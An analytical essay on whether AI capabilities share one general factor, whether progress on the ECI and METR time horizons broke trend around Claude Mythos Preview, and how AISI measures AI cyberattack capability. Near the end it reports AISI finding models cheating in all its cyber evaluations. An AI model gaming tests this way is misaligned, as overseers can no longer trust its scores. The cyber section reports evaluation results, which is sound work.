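Across all six models, the correlation is 0.97, and the first component accounts for over 98% of the variation. A single number for each year (12, 32 or 52) would predict every score to within two points. Yet within each year the correlation is −1, because the model that is better at one skill is worse at the other. Pooling the years would therefore show a very strong general factor but hide the trade-off that a customer choosing between two current models would face.

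Epoch AI acknowledges the problem. METR's time-horizon data cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart rank the same way on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings are more likely to differ from those of other benchmarks.

The same doubt applies to evidence that the index predicts other measures. Ho and colleagues found that estimated ability accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. That makes the index useful for prediction. But ability and time horizon have both risen over the years, so the result is weaker evidence that the two measure the same thing.

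### What remains after correcting for date or size

Three studies have tried to remove the shared trend. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used 96 model configurations (each a model at one reasoning or effort setting) with scores on all twelve benchmarks on a public leaderboard. He estimated the part of each score that release date could predict, subtracted it, and repeated the factor analysis on what was left. Krakauer did much the same with 19 models and five benchmarks.

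In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) corrected for model size instead of date. He used 4,395 open models, ranging from under one billion to over 140 billion parameters, and 19 tasks such as detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects.

| Study | Removed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Zhu** | Release date | First factor's share of shared variation | 74.5% | 59.6% |
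| **Krakauer** | Release date | First component's share of all variation | 90% | 77% |
| **Kearns** | Number of parameters | Average rank correlation | 0.64 | 0.48 |

In each study the general pattern weakens but does not disappear. Krakauer's result differs most clearly from the invented example, because all ten correlations between his five benchmarks remained positive after the correction, averaging 0.71. Models that were unusually good for their date on one benchmark tended to be unusually good on the others.

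The size of the correction is uncertain. Zhu estimates a drop of 14.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a 32.7-point drop to a 5.3-point rise. When he kept only one configuration of each model, the drop was 24.1 points. Krakauer's sample is too small for firm conclusions, as he says.

The correlation that remains after correcting for date need not reflect one general ability either. Companies often release large and small models at about the same time, and the large one usually does better on all the tests, a difference that correcting for date doesn't remove. Zhu's main sample also includes the same model at several effort settings, so some of the common variation may come from how much each configuration reasons before it answers.

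But the correction can remove too much. Zhu points out that newer models bring better data, methods and training, so the part of their scores that follows release date includes real progress. If a single ability had risen smoothly for years and driven every score, subtracting the trend would remove much of the evidence for it. The corrected figures can show whether models released around the same time differ in general ability, but not whether the rise over time had one cause or many.

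Restricting the analysis to the best models raises a similar problem. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) finds that one factor dominates when models of all levels are included, but that scores in the top half of each leaderboard vary along effectively three to five dimensions. This suggests that leading models differ in kind as well as in overall strength, but the analysis chose the top half by average score, which alone makes a general factor look weaker. Among models with the same average, one that does better on one test must do worse on another.

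Krakauer also thinks that the general factor has begun to split. On four benchmarks, its share was 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 but 64% among those released from September 2024, when models trained to reason at length appeared. The drop fits the idea that specialised training is weakening the correlations between abilities, but the later figure comes from only four models, too few to establish a trend.

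His further evidence is partly an effect of arithmetic. After he removed the first component from the scores on five benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations between them became negative, and the average was −0.24. He takes this as a sign of specialised groups of skills beneath the general factor. But the first component gave the five tests almost equal weight, so removing it forces each model's remaining scores to add up to roughly zero. With five tests, that alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative: competition mathematics with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with short programming tasks.

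### Why studies find different numbers of factors

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. The same year, David Ilić found only one general factor. He and Gilles Gignac developed the result in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), which covers 591 models and twelve tests. Their general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in test scores, compared with 40% to 50% in typical studies of people.

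Ilić and Gignac preferred to call this factor "artificial general achievement" rather than artificial general intelligence, since the scores may reflect what models have learned more than how well they handle something new. Their tests were also more alike than those psychologists usually give to people, which may have inflated the figure, and the researchers thought that general intelligence should also show in spatial tasks.

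Later studies haven't settled how many factors there are. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds one factor that accounts for 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Maimon and colleagues (2026) find eight factors among 60 models and 44 benchmarks, but they use a looser rule for keeping factors than parallel analysis. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), 131 of 133 benchmarks correlate positively with the first component, and a second component separates them by subject.

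The ADeLe Team, which has proposed its own method of testing AI, blames the disagreements on which models and tests researchers include. Factor analysis detects only abilities that vary between models, so if every model in a sample can write grammatical English, that ability does not appear as a factor, however important it is. The same is true of an ability that every model lacks. The set of factors can therefore change from one generation of models to the next, even if the tests stay the same. A narrow set of tests also hides abilities that none of them require.

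No single order of difficulty fits both people and AI models. Most people do very well on abstract visual puzzles and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models have shown the opposite pattern. A 2026 extension of the ECI therefore estimated four abilities for each test-taker: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work, and the skills measured by older question-answering tests. It predicted held-out scores much better than a one-ability version.

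However, only 6% of the cells in its table had scores, and repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets of abilities. The results agreed only after the analysts assumed that experts do at least as well as ordinary people on every ability and that newer versions of a model usually improve on older ones. The fourth ability may partly reflect the age of the tests, since several of the benchmarks that define it had not been run on recent models.

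The results also depend on how the scores are treated. Kearns first found a dominant factor with 72% of the shared variation and a smaller one with 16%. When he converted the scores to allow for lucky guesses and the ceiling at 100%, the dominant factor split into two, with 41% and 37%, and a third factor, with 14%, resembled the earlier small one. Kearns had expected the dominant factor to be mostly a stand-in for model size, but the split also appeared in an analysis that left size out, so converting the scores was enough to produce it. When Zhu made a similar conversion on his own data, the first factor's share rose from 74.5% to 91.8%. Because the two conversions had opposite effects, neither result can serve as a general rule about AI models.

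Zhu also tested whether additional factors improve predictions. He withheld each of four benchmarks of professional or agentic work in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A plain average of the other scores accounted for 77% of the variation, and three factors raised this to 81%. The gain was statistically clear with the methods that predicted best, but it reversed with methods based on decision trees. A single number therefore accounts for most of the differences between these models, though probably not all of them.

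The ADeLe Team defines abilities in advance instead of inferring them from the performance of existing models. Its system lists 18, including attention, reasoning and several kinds of knowledge, and rates how much of each a question demands. The team then builds a profile of each model by working out how its success falls as each demand rises. For 15 models facing unfamiliar tasks, these profiles were used to rank questions by how likely the model was to succeed, and they placed a question it answered correctly above one it got wrong in about 73% to 85% of comparisons. This method avoids some of the instability of factor analysis, but its list still depends on human judgement about which abilities are distinct.

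### Where cyber tests fit

There appears to be no published estimate of cyber benchmarks' loadings on the general factor, meaning how closely their scores follow it. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the general index includes almost no cyber tests. To produce a separate Cyber ECI, Epoch AI added 34 cyber tests and fitted them with the others on one scale of ability. This allows comparison, but it assumes the connection between cyber skill and general ability that a loading would measure.

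If a model's Cyber ECI is well above its general ECI, it is better at cyber tasks than its other scores would suggest. That could reveal a one-off jump in cyber skill. But Epoch AI scales the two indices to rise at the same overall pace, so comparing them can't show whether cyber ability has grown faster than general ability. Some models also lack one of the scores. The early version of Claude Mythos Preview, for example, has a Cyber ECI but no general ECI.

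The closest evidence on cyber tests comes from Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a computer's command line. In Zhu's three-factor analysis, after correcting for date, Terminal-Bench loaded very strongly on the same factor as the other benchmarks of agentic and professional work. Cyberattacks use many of the same skills, so cyber tests might load on that factor too. This is a guess from one related benchmark, and parallel analysis supported keeping only one factor.

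Estimating the loading of cyber skill on general ability directly would require testing models released around the same time, with the same scaffold and token budget, on both cyber tasks and tasks far from software. If the best models at cyberattack were also the best at interpreting images and giving legal advice, the loading would be high. If they were the best only at coding and mathematics, cyber skill would look more like part of a cluster with those two skills. It would help to test models of many sizes from several developers, because results from a handful of flagship models can't show whether a pattern is general or reflects a company's priorities.

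### Why a shared factor does not establish a shared cause

Even a high loading would not show why the scores correlate. Psychologists still dispute whether *g* is a real property of the mind or only a useful summary of test scores. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed how a general factor could arise without any general ability. If people had 100 small, unrelated skills and each test drew on a random 50 of them, any two tests would share about 25 skills, so their scores would correlate at around 0.5. With twelve such tests, the first component would account for about 54% of the variation, well within the range Krakauer gives for people.

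Language models could produce a general factor in the same way. Tests of mathematics, science and coding may all require a model to follow instructions, keep track of a long problem and detect its own mistakes. Improving one of these smaller skills would raise many scores a little, even if no single ability determined them all. Krakauer adds that developers train models on overlapping collections of internet text and design them with known benchmarks in mind. Both practices could make scores rise together.

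Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, developers must work on each ability separately, and they pay for all of that work because their customers want many abilities. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world.

Model size offers some support for the deep view, because larger training runs on general text improve many skills together. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of about 0.6 between their general factor and the number of parameters. But size can also reflect a company's budget, since a company that can afford a very large model can also afford more data, practice tasks and staff to tune it.

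Epoch AI considers the Claude pattern slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic worked hard on agentic coding, yet its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. It sees stronger evidence in developers' heavy investment in specialised data and RL practice tasks, which would be less necessary if every gain spread widely. That investment isn't conclusive evidence either, because training on those tasks might itself improve performance elsewhere.

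In the contingent world, a leap in cyberattack ability would not by itself be a reason to expect gains in distant fields. Progress could still be broad, but only while companies could afford to develop each ability.

Epoch AI suggests testing models on unusual tasks that their training did not cover, to see whether the scores still follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what the training covered, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual for a model. Tests that leading models do badly on also attract more attention than tests they do well on, so a collection of surprising benchmarks could make abilities look less connected than they are.

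## Whether overall progress has kept to its trend

An index built from many tests can show how fast AI is improving even if the scores don't reflect a single underlying ability. On the ECI, Epoch AI puts GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 126, and in September 2026 it put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 167. Whether Claude Mythos Preview broke the trend or continued it depends on how fast scores rose before and after April 2026.

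### Testing for a break

A curve that fits past scores well may still predict badly, since a flexible enough curve will fit almost anything. A fairer test is to fit several curves to only the early scores and see which comes closest to the later ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this with eight candidates. The slowest was a straight line, meaning constant progress. Others bent upward to varying degrees, up to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. One candidate used two straight lines, one for reasoning models, which developers train to write out their reasoning at length before they answer, and one for all other models.

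For the ECI, the analysts fitted each curve to scores up to June 2024 and measured its errors on later models. They then added the next model to the data and refitted the curves, repeating this until the end of the record. They had decided in advance to judge the curves by their errors over the following six months. They also dropped data points in turn to see whether this changed which curve did best.

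They ran the test on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index they built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another from WeirdML, a coding test. Progress had sped up on all but WeirdML. Across those three, the pair of separate lines predicted best. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning models gained 14 points a year on the ECI, while the others gained 6.

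The same table allows an estimate of the starting jump. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, 6.6 points above the best earlier model's 130.0. Ordinary progress since June would account for 1.4 of those points, leaving a jump of 5.2, or about ten months of progress at the old rate. Across the 90% interval for o1-mini's score, the jump ranges from three to thirteen months of progress.

Several of the upward-bending curves fit the data nearly as well as the two lines, so Epoch AI can't give a precise growth rate. The cause of the acceleration is also uncertain because, within a few months of each other, developers expanded reinforcement learning, let models use more computing power while answering, and trained them to reason in text. The term "reasoning model" covers all three changes.

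The timing also leaves some doubt about the role of reasoning models. When Epoch AI looked for a single date at which the pace changed, it found a 90% acceleration in the ECI in April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon in October 2024. If the April date is right, the acceleration began five months before o1-mini came out, so reasoning models did not start it. But a break date estimated from a few noisy scores could easily be wrong by that much.

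WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL has not prepared models to work under these limits. It also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a break in the trend. The three accelerating measures all rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where programs can check the answers. The result is therefore at least as consistent with a shared cause behind a cluster of abilities as with one general ability.

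### Time horizons and their ceiling

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of AI progress after the benchmark indices. Its staff time skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then give the same tasks to AI models. The original study covered 170 tasks. Some were small steps that software engineers take constantly, and others were research projects meant to take an expert about eight hours. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates success to the time a person needs:

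*probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (human time ÷ horizon)^steepness)*

A model has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a human as long as the model's horizon. A model with a four-hour horizon and a steepness of 0.7 should complete 73% of one-hour tasks and 27% of sixteen-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be about 33 minutes, so the two versions of the measure can differ greatly for the same model.

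The original study found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and METR's later figures show a faster pace. The horizon is 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

METR is running out of long tasks. AB Statistical Consulting's *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* notes that the longest task takes people 30 hours and that very few take more than 16. Once a model can do nearly everything in the set, its estimated horizon depends on its results on a handful of tasks. In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. This lower bound doesn't show whether the model was on trend.

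AB Statistical Consulting tried to get around the ceiling by predicting horizons from Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which Anthropic publishes for its models. On earlier models, this index accounted for over 99% of the variation in the logarithm of the 50% horizon. Extending the relationship gave Mythos Preview a predicted horizon of 40.3 hours at 50% success and 5.5 hours at 80%. For Claude Opus 4.7, a smaller model announced nine days later, the predictions were 18.8 and 2.6 hours. METR can't check the 40-hour figure without longer tasks, but 5.5 hours is well within the range it can measure.

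### The case for a plateau

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, explain METR's exponential trend in a way that predicts its end. New technologies often improve slowly at first, then quickly, and then level off, which makes an S-shaped curve. Ge and colleagues treat a language model as two such technologies, the pretrained base model and the reasoning that developers add to it, and assume that each multiplies the effect of the other. If reasoning takes off just as base models level off, the product can look exponential throughout, as in this invented example:

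| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Base model** | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| **Multiplier from reasoning** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| **Overall capability** | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 64 |

Someone who saw only the bottom row up to year 6 would expect 128 in year 7. Developers would need another breakthrough to reach that number.

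Ge and colleagues fitted their model to METR's data up to November 2025. They estimated that base models passed their inflection point, after which growth slows, in November 2024, and that reasoning would reach its inflection point in June 2026. Their forecast and METR's are nearly the same until early July 2026. After that, METR's forecast keeps doubling, while theirs levels off unless someone finds an advance as large as reasoning.

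Ge and colleagues also fitted a single S-curve to the whole record, with an inflection point in June 2025. That fit has already failed. An S-curve of this kind reaches half its final height at the inflection point, so the horizon should level off at about twice its June 2025 value. METR's January 2026 table gives GPT-5, released in August 2025, a horizon of 214 minutes, which puts the limit at roughly 430 minutes or less. Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, four days before the date on their paper, went far beyond that limit.

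The two-curve model is harder to judge. In mid-2026 the reasoning curve was halfway to its ceiling, which left room for about one more doubling of the horizon. Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview are about 4.5 points apart on Anthropic's index, and their predicted horizons differ by a factor of 2.1, so a doubling corresponds to roughly four index points. The public ECI rose by 4.5 points between Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June and GPT-6 Astra in September. If the two indices behave alike, that rise was most of the growth that remained possible under the two-curve model, and another of the same size would be strong evidence against it.

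The statistical support for a plateau is weaker than it first appears. On the data Ge and colleagues used, their single S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. But they chose their curve to minimise that error, while METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon. They say this makes the comparison unfair, and that they tested every curve on the same data they used to fit it. They consider both a plateau and continued exponential growth plausible. Epoch AI's test on later models avoids these problems, but none of its eight candidate curves levels off, so it couldn't have supported a plateau.

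### How far above the trend Mythos Preview was

Anthropic's version of the ECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. To look for a break in the trend, Anthropic fitted one line to its record-setting models before a chosen date and another to those after it, then divided the later slope by the earlier one. With three different dates, the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. The highest ratio comes from placing the break at Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was the only model to set a record after that, so the later slope depends on one model and a two-month gap. If Anthropic had announced the same model a month later, that slope would have been about a third lower.

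Mythos Preview's score was also uncertain, because few benchmarks were hard enough for it. When Anthropic recalculated the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, its scores varied widely but still appeared to be above the earlier trend.

Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.7 compares Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 with a line through eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6. The line rises by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview is 5.8 points above it, which is about five months of progress (5.8 / 13.6 = 0.43 years). Opus 4.7 is 1.0 point above the line, which is less than a month of progress and within the margin of error.

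AI Impacts' study of past technologies focused on jumps of more than ten years, about 23 times the size of this one. A ten-year jump on Anthropic's index would be 136 points, while the public ECI rose by 41 points from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra. No realistic release could meet that standard on such a steep trend. The threshold separates nuclear weapons from ordinary explosives, but it is too coarse for an industry where companies release new flagship models every few months.

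The five-month figure compares Mythos Preview only with other Anthropic models. Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's scores to the public ECI so that he could include OpenAI and Google models. Benjamin Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that this conversion put Mythos Preview at about 161. That may be slightly too high, because Anthropic had released two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet and at first set the wrong one to 130 when anchoring its scale.

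A straight line through the eleven reasoning-model records in Epoch AI's table up to March 2026 predicts about 159 for the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A score of 161 is about two months ahead of that trend. Sixteen days after the announcement, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7. Gary Marcus's description of Mythos Preview as "not actually far off trend" is fair for the industry as a whole, although the model was a clear jump for Anthropic.

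The two results use different sets of models for comparison. Todd suspects that they differ because Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks, while the public one depends more on advanced mathematics, but a commenter on his post pointed out that this can't explain this particular gap. Naam's figure is converted from Anthropic's own scores, so any bias in Anthropic's choice of benchmarks carries over to it. An independent ECI score for Mythos Preview, based on public benchmarks, would be better evidence than either result.

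### What could explain the jump

Part of the jump was Anthropic catching up. On the public ECI, Opus 4.6 scored 3.6 points below GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released a month later. Between Opus 4.6 in February and Claude Fable 5 in June, Anthropic's best score rose by 7.5 points, while the industry's usual rate would have added fewer than five. These scores, which Anthropic did not calculate itself, support its claim that it sped up, but they don't explain how it caught up.

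Mythos Preview is most likely ahead of the trend because of its size. Todd notes that it costs about five times as much to use as Anthropic's earlier models, which suggests that it is about five times larger. Zvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* also credits Mythos Preview's size, because Opus 4.7 appeared at almost the same time and was almost exactly on the old trend line. If Anthropic had found a much better way to train models of every size, Opus 4.7 should probably have benefited too. However, price is only a rough guide to size. Zvi adds that Anthropic may also have waited longer before evaluating Mythos Preview, which would make it look further ahead for its date.

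If size caused the jump, later models will not necessarily improve faster. A company can make its largest model five times bigger once, but repeating that every few months would soon require more chips than it could buy. Anthropic's next releases are consistent with this. In May 2026, it reported that Claude Opus 4.8 still did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview.

Tuning to internal benchmarks could also have inflated the score. Anthropic says its greatest uncertainty is the choice of benchmarks, since a different reasonable selection could give the model's strengths more or less weight. The slope ratio stayed fairly stable when Anthropic removed groups of benchmarks and models. Anthropic had the same internal tests when it built Opus 4.7, so general tuning to them should have lifted that model above the line as well. The explanation works only if Anthropic tuned Mythos Preview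 more heavily, or if the tests happen to favor the strengths of large models.

Anthropic rejects the explanation with the greatest consequences, which is that AI had already made the company's research much faster. It interviewed the people responsible for the advances it could identify, and they said the AI models of the time hadn't helped significantly. Anthropic considers this its most direct evidence but concedes that it can't publish the details. It also followed up early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own, and found that each contribution was smaller than people first thought or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

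Timing also makes this explanation less plausible. Staff could not use Mythos Preview widely until late February 2026, so any AI help in building it must have come mainly from weaker models. Todd reads the jump as six months of progress in two, which would require research to go at three times its usual pace. Ryan Greenblatt estimates that AI made researchers about 1.6 times as productive, and Todd calculates that this would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast, because researchers also need computing power. By the same relationship, the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported would make progress about 1.7 times as fast, and tripling the pace would require researchers to become about seventeen times as productive. Anthropic thinks even doubling the pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one its staff reported.

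Another possibility is that models have begun to learn general skills, such as planning and correcting their own errors, that keep working as tasks get longer. In that case scores on agentic tasks should keep rising faster than before. Todd thinks chance or catch-up and an unusually large training run are more plausible. A lasting acceleration should have shown up in the scores of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but it did not, which supports his view for Anthropic's models.

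### Whether capability has a natural scale

All these calculations assume that a one-point gain means the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no measure of AI has this property. One more degree Celsius is always the same increase in temperature. But someone who gets six questions out of ten on a mathematics test is not 50% better at mathematics than someone who gets four. The scores rank the two people but don't measure how far apart they are.

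Whether METR's data show a jump in progress depends on the scale. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same space, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is 1.3 doublings, only slightly above a steady trend. In minutes, the time horizon rose from 293 to 719, and this gain of 426 is larger than all the progress from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, also in minutes, is about thirty times the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Anyone who finds these comparisons absurd has to treat equal ratios of time as equal steps in capability, which makes the exponential trend close to a straight line.

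Lewis thinks the exponential growth in AI's time horizon may have more to do with how long tasks take people than with how AI improves. The time a person needs grows very quickly as a task gets harder for them. An adult can recall a multiplication fact much faster than a child who hasn't memorised it can work it out, but might need weeks of study to answer an exam question that a doctoral student in mathematics could answer far sooner. The length of a task also depends on who does it. METR found that its own engineers finished some tasks from its codebase about ten times as fast as the people it had hired to set the times. If a steady rise in ability lets people do exponentially longer tasks, a steady rise in AI ability would produce an exponential time horizon too.

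The ECI's even spacing comes from assuming that a rise from 50% to 73% on any benchmark is the same gain in ability as a rise from 73% to 88%. Other formulas fit the scores about as well but would space the models differently. Lewis accepts that using another formula would change the details more than the overall shape. But an early version of the index made the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 about twice the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, while many people who had used the models felt that the earlier gap was larger.

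A smooth change of scale can turn a steady curve into a straight line, but it can't remove a sudden change of slope, so this objection alone doesn't explain away the break in 2024. Lewis argues separately against the break on the grounds that the tests themselves changed that year. Researchers introduced many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models do well. On average, these benchmarks separate strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks do. METR's tasks also change in type as they get harder. The easiest quarter are mostly single software actions, most of the rest are longer projects, and the trend speeds up at about the point where models move from the first group to the second.

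Lewis suggests that the two measures might share a flaw, in which case they would not independently confirm an acceleration. WeirdML fits this explanation because it is a single benchmark that did not change partway through, and it shows no acceleration. Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive, because newer tests could be sharper while the index still measured real progress correctly. To settle the question, testers would need a stable set of tasks on which neither 2023 nor 2026 models scored near zero or 100%.

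Measuring how long another company took to match a model requires only a ranking of models, not a scale. If Naam's conversion is about right, OpenAI matched Mythos Preview's overall level in sixteen days. Scale problems matter less to such a lead time, but it doesn't measure how large a step Mythos Preview was.

Lewis thinks money is the least bad measure, because it at least shows what people consider worth paying for. Todd reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eight times in early 2026. Combined growth can speed up even when no company's growth does, because the faster-growing companies make up more of the total each year. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 90 and triples it every year, while another starts with 10 and grows tenfold every year. Their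 combined revenue grows 3.7 times in the first year, 4.9 times in the second and 6.9 times in the third. OpenAI has been growing three to four times a year and Anthropic about ten times, so this effect could explain much of the apparent acceleration.

### How forecasts from trends have fared

Scores from later models are a test of the trend that Mythos Preview seemed to cast doubt on. The table compares them with forecasts from the line fitted to reasoning-model records up to March 2026. That line rises 13.4 points a year.

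| Model | Date in 2026 | Forecast ECI | Actual ECI | Months ahead of the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Mythos Preview** | 7 April | 158.8 | About 161 (Naam's conversion) | 2 |
| **GPT-5.5 Pro** | 23 April | 159.4 | 161.7 | 2 |
| **Claude Fable 5** | 9 June | 161.1 | 162.5 | 1 |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | 3 September | 164.3 | 167 | 2 |

The trend line predicted slightly low scores each time, which might mean that progress has sped up a little since March. But these errors are no larger than the uncertainty in the scores. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, about as wide as six months of progress. Epoch AI also recalculates old scores as new results come in, and its score for Google's Gemini 3 Pro differs by almost a point between the two editions of its table. If Mythos Preview had marked the start of a much faster trend, the gap between the scores and the line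 should have widened over the next five months, but it barely did.

The same method would have failed badly two years earlier. A line through the five record-setting models from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out in June 2024, rises by only 2.3 points a year. It would have predicted a best score of about 134 for September 2026, 33 points too low. Five models are a small sample, but their scores gave no sign of the jump that came with reasoning models a few months later. A straight line has forecast well since then because no further break has been large enough to make it inaccurate.

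Expert judgement doesn't seem to have made up for this weakness. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Simple extrapolation has erred by less than expert judgement since late 2024, though it can't be used to predict when the next break will come.

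## Cyber tests: how fast the ability rose

Mythos Preview was about two months ahead of the industry's trend on general benchmarks, but those include almost no cyber tests, so cyber ability could have risen much faster without moving the general index. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models on cyber tasks since 2023, and its results show a steep rise even before Mythos Preview. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a release from Britain's science and technology ministry (DSIT), reports that success on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to about 50% in 2025. No model could complete AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time.

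These percentages depend on how hard the tasks at each level are, so the pace they show isn't comparable with other measures. To get a comparable pace, AISI estimates a time horizon, as METR does for software work.

### How AISI measures the pace

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, explains the method. In each task, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained target. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the rest. The model works with a simple scaffold and may use up to 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI uses the model's successes and failures to estimate its 80% horizon, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from September 2025. AISI then fits an exponential curve to the results of the best models at each date to calculate how long the horizon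 takes to double.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, counting from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. The first rate multiplies the horizon by 2.8 in a year, and the second by 5.9.

Some of this revision may reflect a change in the data. If both curves started in late 2024, the horizon would have had to more than triple between November and February. That is possible, since several strong models came out that winter, but the November curve may also have covered a different period. Leaving out each model in turn gives doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the February estimate doesn't depend much on any one model. The February estimate is also close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculates from METR's software results.

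Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both curves. AISI said it was unclear whether their results were an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend.

### Where the scale runs out

AISI can't say precisely how far above the trend the two models were, because they solved almost all the tasks. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit. METR had the same problem with its software tasks. Estimates beyond the length of the longest tasks depend on how quickly the analyst assumes success declines as tasks get longer.

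Six tasks are also a small sample. A model that always solves four in five tasks of this length and always fails the rest would still have a 26% chance of solving all of a random six (0.8⁶ = 0.26). A perfect record therefore doesn't show that the model's horizon is much longer than the tasks. AISI has only a few human timings for these tasks, so their lengths are uncertain too. If experts needed half as long as AISI believes, the measured horizon would be twice the true one, an error equal to 4.7 months of progress at the February rate.

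The token limit probably makes progress look slower than it is. In work with the security company Irregular, AISI found that many older models stopped improving after a modest token budget, while models since November 2025 could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger. A fixed limit therefore holds back new models more than old ones. But without a limit, success rates become too high for AISI to calculate a horizon. Cheating could bias the results the other way, by inflating any scores that testers failed to correct. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

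The time an expert needs for a task is only a rough guide to how many tokens a model needs. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* describes a simulated network attack that takes an expert about 20 hours, less than twice as long as the longest narrow task. No model AISI tested could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens, twelve times the limit for a narrow task.

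### Steps completed and attacks completed

That simulation is The Last Ones, a cyber range with about twenty machines, on which a complete attack takes 32 steps. The model starts with access to the network. Nobody defends the network, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute gave each leading model ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to finish, which it did in three of its ten attempts. Its average was 38% higher than Opus 4.6's, but the share of attempts that finished rose from zero to 30%.

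All-or-nothing scoring can account for much of this contrast. Suppose every step has the same chance of success, independent of the others, and an attempt ends at the first failure. The formula *p^k*, from the dispute over emergent abilities, then gives the chance of completing the attack. Adding up the chances of completing each step gives the average number of steps:

| Success per step | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Attacks completed |
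|---|---|---|
| **95%** | 15 | 19% |
| **97%** | 20 | 38% |
| **98%** | 23 | 52% |
| **99%** | 27 | 72% |

An average of 16 steps corresponds to about 95.3% success per step, and an average of 22 to about 97.6%. On these assumptions, Mythos Preview's failure rate per step was about half that of Opus 4.6, at 2.4% compared with 4.7%. The formula also predicts that Opus 4.6 would complete about two attacks in ten attempts, and Mythos Preview four or five. They actually completed zero and three, but ten attempts are too few to reject the formula.

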